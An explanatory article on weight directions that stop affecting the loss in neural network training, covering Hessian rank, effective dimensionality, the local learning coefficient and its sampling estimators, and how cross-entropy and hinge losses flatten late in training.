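# Weight Directions That Stop Affecting the Loss Late in Neural Network Training

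## What does it mean for the loss to stop depending on a weight direction?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over the examples. Large networks have many settings of the weights with the same loss, and these settings are often connected, so the weights can change continuously from one to another without changing the loss. Researchers study this freedom because it bears on how complex the learned function really is and how well it works on new data.

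A network with d weights can be pictured as a point in d-dimensional weight space, with the loss as the height above each point. A direction in this space is a way of changing the weights together in fixed proportions. The gradient is the vector of the loss's first derivatives and gives the slope in every direction. The Hessian is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives and gives the curvature. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along it. The eigenvalue is large and positive across a steep-walled valley, negative where the loss curves downwards, and zero where the loss doesn't bend to second order. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and the number of non-zero eigenvalues is the rank.

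At each training step, the optimiser estimates the gradient of this surface from a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short way against it. The estimate varies slightly from batch to batch, and this random variation is called gradient noise.

Trained networks have strong curvature in very few directions. Sagun and colleagues (2016) found that the Hessian is degenerate in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) describe the typical spectrum as a few large outliers above a dense bulk of near-zero eigenvalues in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*. But a near-zero eigenvalue can mean several different things, and a model with two weights is enough to distinguish them.

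### A model with two weights

Take a model that multiplies its input x by two weights in turn, so that its output is abx. Suppose the right answer is tx for some target product t, and the inputs have an average square of 1. The average squared error is then

L(a, b) = (ab − t)².

The loss L(a, b) = (ab − t)² has gradient components 2b(ab − t) and 2a(ab − t). Its Hessian has diagonal entries 2b² and 2a², and both off-diagonal entries are 4ab − 2t.

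When the target is 1, the loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so the data determine the product of the two weights but not their ratio. These points form a hyperbola with one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Each branch is a minimum-loss set, which is a connected set of weight settings that share the lowest loss in their region. At every point on the curve, the Hessian has rank 1. Its eigenvalue is 2(a² + b²) for the direction (b, a), which cuts across the curve, and 0 for the direction (a, −b), which runs along it.

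If the target is 0 instead, the loss becomes a²b². In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) contrasts this loss with an ordinary quadratic bowl. It is zero along both the a-axis and the b-axis, which cross at the origin. Elsewhere on these axes the Hessian still has rank 1, but at the origin every second derivative is zero, so the rank is 0.

| Target | Point (a, b) | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Rank |
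|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 4 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (10, 0.1) | 0 | 200.02 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 2 and −2 | 2 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The weights still affect the loss at the crossing, although a rank of 0, read literally, would mean that they don't. A step along the diagonal a = b = s raises the loss to s⁴. The blog post *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* works through a similar example, and its author calls the count of zero ridiculous.

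### Four directions that look alike

With the target at 1, multiplying a by any positive number and dividing b by the same number leaves their product unchanged, so the output stays the same for every input. This freedom comes from the architecture and holds for any data, which makes it a symmetry direction. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue the counterparts in real networks. Between two layers with no nonlinearity, one can insert any invertible matrix together with its inverse. With ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, one can scale a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor. The query and key matrices in the attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, have the same freedom as the linear case. Swapping two hidden units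 also preserves the function, but a swap is a discrete change, so it gives no direction along which the weights can move continuously.

An exact symmetry of the loss does not always give the Hessian a zero eigenvalue. Kühn and Rosenow point out that it is guaranteed to do so only where the gradient is zero. In the two-weight model with target 1, the loss is 9 at the point (2, 2) and everywhere else on the curve ab = 4. The curvature at (2, 2) along the tangent to that curve is still −6, because a straight step along the tangent leaves the curve and lowers the loss.

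Along the diagonal at the crossing, by contrast, the loss is flat to second order but rises at fourth order: it is 0.0001 for s = 0.1 and 1 for s = 1. With the target at 1, a straight step from (1, 1) to (1 + s, 1 − s) also raises the loss by exactly s⁴. But a path from (1, 1) can bend to follow the hyperbola and keep the loss at zero, whereas no curve of zero loss leaves the crossing along the diagonal. The Hessian contains only second derivatives, so it can't distinguish these two cases. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that at a local minimum the Hessian's rank is at most twice the local learning coefficient, a measure of degeneracy that takes higher-order terms into account. So if the rank is wrong as a count of the directions that matter, it is too low.

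Some directions are flat only because of what the training data contain. Suppose the model has a second input z with its own weight c, so that the output is abx + cz, and z is zero in every training example. The weight c can then take any value without affecting the training loss, but the term cz adds c to the output on a new example with z = 1. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes the same thing inside a network. If some fixed weighted sum of a layer's activations is zero on every training example, this gives one flat direction for each unit in the next layer. The post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* gives a counting argument. Each training example with a single output puts at most one constraint on a small movement of the weights, so N weights and k examples normally leave at least N − k directions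 in which no training output changes.

Kühn and Rosenow trained a three-layer network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, then copied its weights into a linear comparison model. They also rescaled the inputs so that only the 100 input directions with the most variance contributed much. In the linear model, 383,232 weight directions were symmetries, which left the function unchanged for any input. Another 26,748 changed it only along the low-variance input directions, and the remaining 900 had substantial curvature. These counts don't hold exactly for the original network, because its ReLUs give most of the symmetry directions a small curvature. But the original network's 5,000 most curved directions covered about 95% of those 900, so the linear count is a fair guide to where the curvature is, at least for this one classifier, which had only 53% test accuracy.

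A zero gradient is the weakest of these kinds of evidence that the loss has stopped depending on a direction. At (1, 1) with target 1, the slope is zero in every direction, as it is at every minimum. This includes the direction straight across the valley, where the curvature is 4 and a small step s in both weights raises the loss by about 4s². The origin with target 1 is more misleading. It is a saddle, where the gradient is also zero but the loss is 1, well above the minimum. The eigenvalues there are 2 and −2, so the loss rises along one diagonal and falls along the other. Training can linger near a saddle, which flattens the loss curve even though the loss still depends on both directions.

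### Tolerance, distance and dataset

A *slack direction* is a direction in weight space along which the weights can move some distance while the loss changes by no more than a stated tolerance. Saying that the loss "does not depend on this direction" means little without specifying the tolerance, the distance and the dataset.

Bushnaq and colleagues show why the tolerance matters with a one-weight example, the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c very small. With c = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.0001, w can reach about 0.1, and the quartic term sets that limit almost alone. If the tolerance is 10⁻¹², w can only reach about 0.0001, and the quadratic term sets the limit; the quartic term alone would have allowed ten times as much. The same weight therefore looks flat to second order at the larger tolerance and ordinarily curved at the smaller one. The changeover comes at a loss of around c⁴ (the paper prints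 c to the power ¼, but setting the two terms equal gives c⁴). They regard the choice of tolerance as an open problem, and one of their suggestions is to base it on the variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

Because of the symmetries, moving the same distance from two equivalent points can change the loss by different amounts. With target 1, raising b by 0.1 from the point (1, 1) gives a loss of 0.01. Raising b by 0.1 from (10, 0.1), where the model computes the same function, gives a loss of 1. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) makes the general point that such symmetries leave raw distance and raw flatness hard to interpret. That paper and *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) both treat all equivalent copies of a network as a single point and measure flatness in the resulting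 space. How far the weights can move also depends on whether the path may bend. From (1, 1), with a loss tolerance of 0.0001, a straight path along the tangent reaches the tolerance after a distance of about 0.14, while a path along the hyperbola never reaches it.

The dataset matters because a weight direction that has no effect on the loss over the training set can still affect it on later inputs, as with the weight c on the missing input z.

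### Same loss, different outputs

An unchanged loss is a weaker condition than an unchanged output. If the network doesn't fit the data perfectly, the error on one example can grow while the error on another shrinks by just enough to keep the average the same. Zhao and colleagues mention a simpler case, a linear network whose loss depends only on the inner products between its outputs for pairs of inputs. Rotating all the outputs together changes them but leaves the loss exactly the same.

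To exclude such cases, Bushnaq and colleagues define a *behavioral loss*, the average squared distance between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original on the training data. Any change of weights that keeps this at zero also keeps the ordinary training loss fixed, but the reverse is not always true. When the network fits the training data perfectly under squared error, the two conditions are equivalent, because only one set of outputs has zero loss. In a reply to a commenter, *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* concedes that behaviour can change at constant loss, though not at a global minimum of this kind. Neither condition guarantees that the outputs stay the same on inputs outside the training set.

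### Established words for slack

"Slack" is a working term that overlaps with several established ones. *Degeneracy* generally means that some weights can vary locally without changing the loss, though many writers use "degenerate" more narrowly, for a Hessian with zero eigenvalues. *Singular* describes a whole model, not a direction. Muta and Imaizumi use it for models where more than one setting of the weights minimises the error, or where the Hessian at a minimum is degenerate. Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, place deep networks firmly in this class. *Flat* usually refers to small Hessian eigenvalues at one point.

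*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026), a single-author preprint, distinguishes sloppy directions from dead ones. Along a *sloppy* direction, the model's predictions respond weakly to changes in the weights. Along a *dead* direction, this sensitivity falls to zero as the weights approach an exact fit, at a rate set by a whole number. The loss can still rise at high order along a dead direction, as it does along the diagonal at the crossing. Both kinds of direction count as slack if the tolerance is loose enough for the distance in question.

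### The late phase of training

The *late phase* is the part of training after the loss has nearly stopped falling but while the weights are still moving. In an early demonstration, *Stuck in a What?*, Lipton (2016) trained convolutional networks with 819,557 weights on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for 200 passes through the data and recorded the weights along the way. Every network had reached a training error of 0.000 by the hundredth pass, but the weights kept moving afterwards. Lipton concluded that they were crossing large flat basins rather than settling at a point.

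The weights do keep moving, but it is less certain than Lipton suggests that the loss is flat where they move. Error counts wrong answers, so it can stay at zero while the loss is still falling. Lipton also used dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Both keep changing the weights after the network has fitted every example. Sagun and colleagues add that training in practice stops where the gradient is small but not zero and some Hessian eigenvalues are still slightly negative. The weights may therefore not be on a minimum-loss set in the late phase.

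## How are the directions that still matter counted?

The simplest count is the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. Computed eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so measuring the rank for a trained network requires a cut-off. If the Hessian at a minimum has eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01, its rank is 3, but a cut-off of 0.1 gives a count of 2 and a cut-off of 10 gives a count of 1. The count also doesn't depend on how far each eigenvalue lies above the cut-off, although a small step in the direction with eigenvalue 100 raises the loss 10,000 times as much as an equal step in the direction with eigenvalue 0.01.

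### A graded count

In 1992 MacKay applied a smoother count to neural networks, and Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) revived it in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* under its old name, effective dimensionality. Each eigenvalue h contributes a fraction between 0 and 1:

N = Σ h / (h + α)

The positive constant α sets how much curvature counts as high. With α = 1, the three eigenvalues above contribute 100/101 ≈ 0.99, 1/2 = 0.5 and 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.01, for a total of 1.5.

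The formula comes from Bayesian linear regression, where each weight has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/α before any data arrive. The data add curvature h in some direction and shrink the variance there to 1/(h + α), so h/(h + α) is the fraction of the original variance that the data remove. Maddox and colleagues prove that, as in the earlier argument, when weights outnumber examples the variance doesn't shrink in the surplus directions, so those directions add nothing to the sum.

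Effective dimensionality depends heavily on α. For the same three eigenvalues, α = 0.01 gives about 2.5 and α = 100 gives about 0.51, so a reported value means little without its α. Large networks have too many eigenvalues to compute, so Maddox and colleagues computed only the largest ones, on the grounds that the near-zero ones add little. This is accurate only if the near-zero eigenvalues also add little in total. A million eigenvalues of 0.001 add almost 1,000 to the sum when α is 1.

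Rescaling the weights also changes the sum. In the two-weight model with loss (ab − 1)², with α = 1, the sum is 0.8 at (1, 1) and 0.995 at the equivalent point (10, 0.1). Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and compare only models with the same parameterisation. This helps but doesn't remove the problem, because these two points belong to the same model.

The sum is also unreliable away from a minimum. At the saddle (0, 0) of the same loss, the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, and the formula gives 2/3 + 2, or about 2.67 effective dimensions for a model with two weights. The formula uses only second derivatives, so it gives 0 wherever the rank is 0, including at the crossing of the loss (ab)², where the weights still matter.

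### Counting by volume

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, avoids second derivatives altogether. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for singular models, and mathematicians know the same number as the real log canonical threshold. Take a small neighbourhood of a minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in it whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

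V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The whole number m is the multiplicity. It is 1 in simple cases, and when it is larger it adds a slowly varying logarithm.

If a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the weights within the tolerance ε run from −√ε to √ε, a range of 2ε^(1/2), so the exponent λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. If the loss doesn't depend on w, the range is the same for every ε and λ is 0. When the tolerance falls by a factor of 10,000, the range falls by a factor of 100 in the quadratic case and 10 in the quartic case, and doesn't change in the flat case.

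Contributions to the LLC add when the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights. A loss of u² + v⁴, with a third weight that has no effect, has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 0 = 3/4. An ordinary minimum with d curved directions has an LLC of d/2, so twice the LLC is comparable to a number of dimensions.

Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symmetries and Singularities* that a finite symmetry, such as swapping units, leaves the local learning coefficient (LLC) unchanged, because it only multiplies the low-loss volume by a constant. Directions along a continuous symmetry contribute 0 to the LLC. They calculate the LLC for the query and key matrices of an attention head, each of size d by k. If the combined matrix has full rank k and the data determine it, the LLC is (2dk − k²)/2. For a head of 64 dimensions in a model of width 768, that is 47,104, compared with 49,152 if all 98,304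 weights counted in full. The exact symmetry accounts for about 4% of the weights, so any much larger degeneracy in such a head would have to come from another source, such as a combined matrix of lower rank.

When weights multiply each other, the contributions no longer simply add. The loss (ab)² is zero along the a-axis and zero along the b-axis, so adding the values for the two axes would give 0 + 0 = 0. But the area within the tolerance does shrink. Inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, it is

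4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) explains that when a loss is a product of powers of different weights, its exponent, the local learning coefficient (LLC), is the smallest of the factors' contributions. For the loss a²b², each factor contributes 1/2, so the LLC is 1/2, and the multiplicity is 2 because the two factors tie. The loss a²b⁴ has an LLC of 1/4 because b⁴ contributes only 1/4.

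The rank drops from 1 on the arms to 0 at the crossing, while the LLC stays at 1/2. The low-loss area around the crossing is larger than that of a plain valley with loss b² in the same square only by a logarithmic factor, which is 5.6 at ε = 0.0001.

| Loss and point | Rank | Eigenvalue sum, α = 1 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ab − 1)² at (1, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 1/2 |
| (ab − 1)² at (10, 0.1) | 1 | 0.995 | 1/2 |
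| (ab)² at (1, 0) | 1 | 0.67 | 1/2 |
| (ab)² at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bowl with eigenvalues 100, 1, 0.01 | 3 | 1.5 | 3/2 |

The agreement in the last row is a coincidence. The eigenvalue sum is 1.5 because it counts one direction almost fully, one by half and one hardly at all, while the LLC is 3/2 because it counts all three in full, at 1/2 each. The LLC is an exponent that describes how fast the range of each weight shrinks, not how wide it was at first, so a curvature of 0.01 counts as much as a curvature of 100. This makes the LLC the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), which is an advantage over the eigenvalue sum, but it also means that a direction with almost no effect at any practical tolerance can still count in full.

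### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

In principle, one can find the local learning coefficient (LLC) exactly by changing coordinates until the loss becomes a simple product. Such a change of coordinates always exists, but nobody can compute it in practice for a typical network. Researchers usually estimate the LLC instead with a sampling method from Lau and colleagues, which Cai (2026) describes in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*.

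1. Start from the trained weights w*, and give every weight setting w a probability proportional to exp(−βL(w)), so that settings with lower loss are more likely. This is a *tempered posterior*. In Bayesian statistics β would be the number of training examples n, but a common choice here is the smaller value n/log n, which for 60,000 examples is about 5,450.
2. Multiply this by a Gaussian factor exp(−|w − w*|²/2r²), which keeps the samples within a distance of order r from w*. This is the *localisation*, and it is what makes the result a statement about one solution.
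3. Draw samples by a noisy form of training, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights down the gradient of a small batch, pulls them slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise.
4. Average the loss over the samples, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by β.

We can see why this works from a single weight with loss w². If we ignore the localisation, the tempered posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2β), so the average excess loss is 1/(2β), and multiplying by β gives 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/4 for loss w⁴ and 0 for a flat direction.

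The localisation is not harmless, though. In a quadratic bowl with curvature h, it changes the contribution of that direction from 1/2 to

½ · h / (h + 1/(βr²))

This is exactly half of MacKay's term, with α equal to 1/(βr²). The estimator therefore counts a quadratic direction only if its curvature is well above a threshold set by β and r. The relationship seems to hold roughly in trained networks as well. Shirodkar computed half the eigenvalue sum from an approximate curvature matrix, for networks of width 128 trained with seven optimisers, and compared it with sampling estimates for individual blocks. The rank correlation was 0.82 for the feed-forward blocks and 0.79 for the attention blocks. It was only 0.29 for a bare rank or a count of dead units.

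Several things can make the estimate inaccurate. The sampler takes steps of finite size, which widens the distribution it draws from. For the loss w², the correct value is 0.5, but Cai's formula gives 0.526 at one step size and 0.556 at twice that size. At a crossing, the average converges slowly. With β = 10,000 and r = 2, the correct average for the loss (ab)² is about 0.43, because the logarithm is not yet negligible. By Cai's formula, β would have to be roughly 10⁴¹ to bring the average within 0.01 of its limit of 1/2 with the same r.

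The estimate is also sensitive to errors in the baseline, the loss at w*. At β = 10,000, a quadratic direction raises the average loss by only 0.00005, so an error of 0.001 in the baseline shifts the estimate by 10. In Cai's toy experiment, using the lowest noisy loss along the path instead of the true minimum gave an estimate of about 11 when the coefficient was actually 1/2.

The sampler has to be retuned for each real network. Shirodkar treats its estimates as a way to rank models, because they drift away from the true coefficient as width grows in models where that coefficient is known. The sampler converged to a positive estimate for only eleven of the eighteen checkpoints in one set from networks trained on modular addition. Varadarajan and colleagues also say that the estimate is hard to compute at scale and that its accuracy is a concern.

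### Negative estimates and noisy losses

Estimates of the coefficient are often negative when the weights are not at a minimum, even though a coefficient defined by volume can't be. This happens because the samples move downhill, so their average loss is lower than the loss at w*. For a loss with constant gradient g, Cai shows that the estimate is −β²r²|g|². With β = 10,000 and r = 0.01, a slope of only 0.01 gives an estimate of −1. A positive estimate away from a minimum can also mislead, since it can be the sum of a curvature term and a negative slope term.

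Cai tested how much the choice of baseline loss affects the estimate, using five small networks trained on the MNIST digits for 100 passes through the data. With the loss at the checkpoint as the baseline, the average estimate was −3,161 after the first pass, 253 after the fortieth and 373 after the hundredth. With the lowest loss found along the sampling path as the baseline, it was 235, 117 and 91 after the same passes. Both versions use the same samples, so only the baseline explains why the estimate rises late in training in the first version but falls in the second.

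In 2019, Imai proposed multiplying the variance of the loss across the samples by β², which also gives 1/2 for a quadratic direction. This method needs no baseline for the unknown minimum loss, because subtracting a constant from the loss doesn't change its variance. However, it is sensitive to noise. If each loss comes from a small batch of examples, the variance includes differences between batches as well as differences between weight settings. Cai separated the two by evaluating every sampled setting on several fresh batches and subtracting the variance among those repeats.

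In the MNIST networks, batch noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at the fortieth pass. Removing this noise reversed the late trend in measured complexity. Between the fortieth and hundredth passes, the raw estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected estimate rose from 180 to 228. The corrected estimate fell early and rose late in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localisation width.

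But a slope in the loss also inflates the variance, by β²r²|g|² for the plain slope above, so the corrected figure doesn't measure the LLC alone. The late rise disappears when Cai removes the linear part of the loss, so Cai treats the result as a diagnostic tied to the chosen localisation width. The result also covers only one architecture on one dataset.

### The coefficient at a finite loss scale

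The definition of the LLC takes the tolerance to zero, while every measurement uses a finite tolerance. In the sampling estimator that tolerance is roughly 1/β. The one-weight loss c²w² + w⁴ shows how far apart the two can be. Its LLC is 1/2 for any non-zero c, because the quadratic term always wins close enough to the minimum. At a finite tolerance one can instead measure the local exponent, meaning the rate at which the logarithm of the volume changes with the logarithm of the tolerance. If the tolerance lets the weight reach a distance w, this works out as

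(c² + w²) / (2c² + 4w²)

With c = 0.1, the changeover between the two terms comes at a loss of around c⁴, or 0.0001.

| Loss tolerance | Reach of w | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.251 |
| 0.01 | 0.308 | 0.262 |
| 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.362 |
| 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.495 |

Down to a loss tolerance of about 0.01, the weight behaves like a quartic direction, with an exponent close to 1/4. The exponent starts to rise around 0.0001 and is almost 1/2 by 0.000001. A measurement at the coarser scale would correctly show that the direction is degenerate for changes in loss of that size, but it is not degenerate at the exact minimum, where the Hessian has full rank.

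Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, split the patterns in sequence data into components they call modes, ordered by strength. They show theoretically that LLC estimates are also insensitive to modes below a certain strength. The estimate then describes the loss for a simplified version of the data, and β determines how much detail that version keeps.

### Vaintrob's objection

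If the measured number depends on the scale, exact singularities, the special points that the theory is about, may not have much to do with it. Vaintrob argues in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that they mostly don't. Vaintrob accepts the estimator and agrees that the volume of low-loss weights at a given tolerance is the right thing to measure, but disputes that this volume reflects the geometry of an exact singularity.

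The example is a network with one input, 128 hidden units and 256 weights, trained to output zero for every input. The hidden units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. If all the output weights are zero, the other 128 weights can take any value without changing the output, so the LLC is at most 128/2 = 64. Vaintrob took 64 to be its exact value.

Vaintrob then writes the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard set of curves that oscillate more and more, so the loss is the sum of their squared coefficients. For a tanh network, the coefficients shrink very quickly as the curves oscillate more, so at any given tolerance only the first few are large enough to matter. Each of these can add at most 1/2 to the estimate. Their number grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of examples, and in a sampling experiment the estimate grew at about that rate. On these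 figures, the estimate would approach 64 only with an astronomically large dataset. With smaller datasets, the network is much more degenerate than its exact singularity implies.

An earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues more generally that singularity is fragile, because almost any small change to a loss function destroys it. For example, the loss w⁴ has an LLC of 1/4, but adding even a tiny quadratic term raises it to 1/2. Symmetries guaranteed by the architecture survive such changes, but according to the post they are small compared with the degeneracy that people measure. The post also gives the example of a product of two matrices trained to match a given weight matrix. If some of the target's singular values (its strengths in different directions) are exactly zero, the exact theory predicts extra degeneracy. In real weight matrices, the singular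 values fall off gradually, roughly as a power law, so there is no natural cutoff for treating them as zero. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) adds that finite data and unfinished training spread the plausible weights over a sizeable region even without a singularity.

The tanh example contains a mistake. In the replies to Vaintrob's post, a commenter pointed out that the exact coefficient is much lower than 64, and Watanabe wrote to Vaintrob with the same correction. Vaintrob accepted it but held that the central argument survives. The commenter was inclined to agree, but noted that the argument works only if the exact coefficient grows with the width of the network. The coefficient doesn't grow with width in a two-layer linear network learning zero. The correction also weakens the claim about astronomical datasets. Because the estimate grows as the square of log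 n, it reaches a ceiling ten times lower with only about the cube root of the original number of examples.

The best reply draws on a paper by Chen and Murfet that another commenter raised. If estimates leave out weak patterns in the data, the relevant singularity is that of the simplified problem, and it need not be exact in the full one. Vaintrob likes the paper but thinks it misses the point, because it simplifies the training signal and then still explains the result purely by geometry.

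The loss c²w² + w⁴ suggests a way to tell who is right in a given case, which is to repeat an LLC estimate at many values of β and look for a range where it stays nearly constant. The exponent for this loss stays near 1/4 between tolerances of 1 and 0.01, so the simpler loss w⁴ describes it over that range, even though w⁴ is not the true loss. This works because the scales at which the quartic and quadratic terms dominate are clearly separated. The tanh network has no such separation, and its estimate keeps drifting as the tolerance falls. When an estimate does stay nearly constant, a nearby singularity is a reasonable explanation. Otherwise it still measures volume at the chosen scale, but it would be a mistake to read it as the exponent of any particular singularity.

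### Reading the order of a single direction

The measures so far each give one total for a network or a block of it. Shirodkar proposes a method that measures a single dead direction from one saved checkpoint, without sampling. It aims to find the direction's *order* k, which is half the exponent with which the loss rises along it, so k is 1 for an ordinary quadratic direction and 2 for a quartic one. The direction contributes 1/(2k) to the LLC.

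The method uses the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in the weights. At a distance s along a dead direction of order k, the Fisher information grows in proportion to s^(2(k − 1)). Plotted on logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope 2(k − 1), which gives k. In the two-weight model with target 0, moving along the diagonal a = b = s gives the output s²x. The output's sensitivity to s is proportional to s, so the Fisher information is proportional to s². The slope is therefore 2, so k is 2 and the contribution is 1/4.

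Finding the direction is the harder part, because a random direction in a large network will almost certainly look ordinary. Shirodkar searches the covariances of each layer's inputs and of the gradients at its outputs for combinations in which one or the other nearly vanishes. The scan then moves the weights along the candidate direction and fits the slope over the range of distances that gives the straightest line. Exact symmetries can be mistaken for dead directions. A symmetry whose path curves also gives a slope of 2 in a straight-line scan, but the method tells them apart because the response is four to six orders of magnitude weaker than in a direction that matters.

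Shirodkar tested the method mainly on cases where theory predicts the order. When both the incoming and outgoing weights of a hidden unit have collapsed to zero, the order is 2 if the unit's activation function is ReLU or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and 3 if it is squared ReLU. The method recovered these values in constructed networks. In small vision transformers trained from scratch on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, it gave averages of 3.00 for squared ReLU and about 2.02 for GELU. For deep linear networks with 3, 4 and 5 layers, where the order should equal the depth, it gave 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07.

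The method does not work in every case. A deep transformer trained with the optimiser Muon had no dead direction clean enough to measure. In a small network with noisy targets, the optimiser AdamW left the spare units fitting the noise, and the measured order was wrong. Shirodkar also says that language models in standard pretraining have usually not formed dead directions of this kind, so the method has nothing to measure.

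The individual orders also don't always determine the total. At the crossing in the two-weight model, the diagonal contributes 1/4 on its own, while the LLC of the whole point is 1/2. Combining the orders requires knowing how the zero-loss sets intersect. Shirodkar's procedure for combining them gave the exact coefficient in twelve simple cases but failed for wide linear networks with several layers. For a large network, the sampling estimator remains the practical way to get a total.

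All of these tests come from a single-author preprint by Shirodkar, and some reuse networks and measurements from earlier papers in the same series. The strongest results are for directions whose order was known in advance. In a large trained network there is no exact coefficient to compare with, so the main check available is agreement with the sampling estimator, which is a weaker test. A rough estimate of the LLC based on counting dead units had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the sampled values across just seven models.

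## How does a weight lose its influence on the output?

Moving a weight changes the network's outputs, and the change in the outputs changes the loss. A weight can stop affecting the loss at either step. If moving it no longer changes the outputs, the weight has lost its influence on what the network computes, at least on the training data. If the outputs still change but the loss does not, the network's behaviour can change considerably along a direction in which the loss looks flat.

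### Fitted examples stop pulling

Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. With two classes, the network can produce a single score z in favour of the right answer, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The second derivative of the loss with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

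An appendix to *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) explains how this affects the curvature in weight space. The main part of the Hessian is an average over the examples, and each example contributes p(1 − p) times the square of the score's slope with respect to the weights. The slope measures how strongly the output responds to the weights, and p(1 − p) is the curvature of the loss with respect to the score.

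In the two-weight model with input 1, the score is z = ab and its squared slope is a² + b². At a = b = 1, p is 0.73, p(1 − p) is 0.197 and the squared slope is 2, so the product of the last two is about 0.39. If training raises both weights to 2.63, p reaches 0.999 and the squared slope rises to 13.8, but the product falls to about 0.014. The score is then about seven times as sensitive to the weights, as measured by the squared slope, while this part of the loss curvature has fallen by a factor of nearly 30.

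Real networks can behave the same way. The 2021 paper reports this for a network trained to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The largest eigenvalue of the output part rose throughout training, while the sharpness fell at the end. The same happened with all ten classes. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, training can lower the loss further just by scaling up the last layer, which pushes every p towards 1. The loss's second derivative with respect to the output is constant under squared error, so curvature can't fall for this reason.

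*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The Hessian is roughly a polynomial in the weights multiplied by a decaying exponential, so it eventually shrinks as the weights grow. A fall in sharpness late in a cross-entropy run is therefore weak evidence that any weight has lost its influence on the output.

A near-zero Hessian isn't strong evidence that the weights can move far without changing the loss much. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, prove that the cross-entropy Hessian shrinks to zero as every example approaches a perfect fit, provided that the scores' derivatives stay bounded. But in all six combinations of model and task they tested, the flat region was narrow and the loss rose steeply outside it.

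The walls of the flat region come from the exponential in the loss. If the right answer's score leads a wrong answer's by a margin m, that wrong answer adds about e^(−m) to the loss. At one low-loss point in a small transformer trained on modular division, the average margin was about 17, so a wrong answer at that margin adds only about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Along the step direction of the optimiser, Adam, the rates at which the margins changed had a standard deviation of about 230,000 per unit of distance in the paper's scaling. A margin of 17 that shrinks at that rate reaches zero after a distance of about 0.00007. A typical step was about as long as the flat region was wide, so an ordinary update could carry the weights onto the wall. Tang and colleagues measured only Adam's step direction, so the flat region may be wider in other directions.

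### Satisfied examples and jamming

With a hinge loss, a well-fitted example stops contributing altogether. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, use the version

½ · max(0, ½ − yf)²

where f is the network's output and y is the label, either +1 or −1. Once yf is above ½, the example is satisfied, and its loss, gradient and curvature are all exactly zero.

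Suppose the two-weight model has a single example with input 1 and label +1. The loss is zero wherever ab is at least ½, which is a region of the plane. At (1, 1), a small change to the weights in any direction leaves the loss at zero, and both weights can shrink together to about 0.71 before the loss starts to rise. The LLC there is 0, although the output still depends on both weights.

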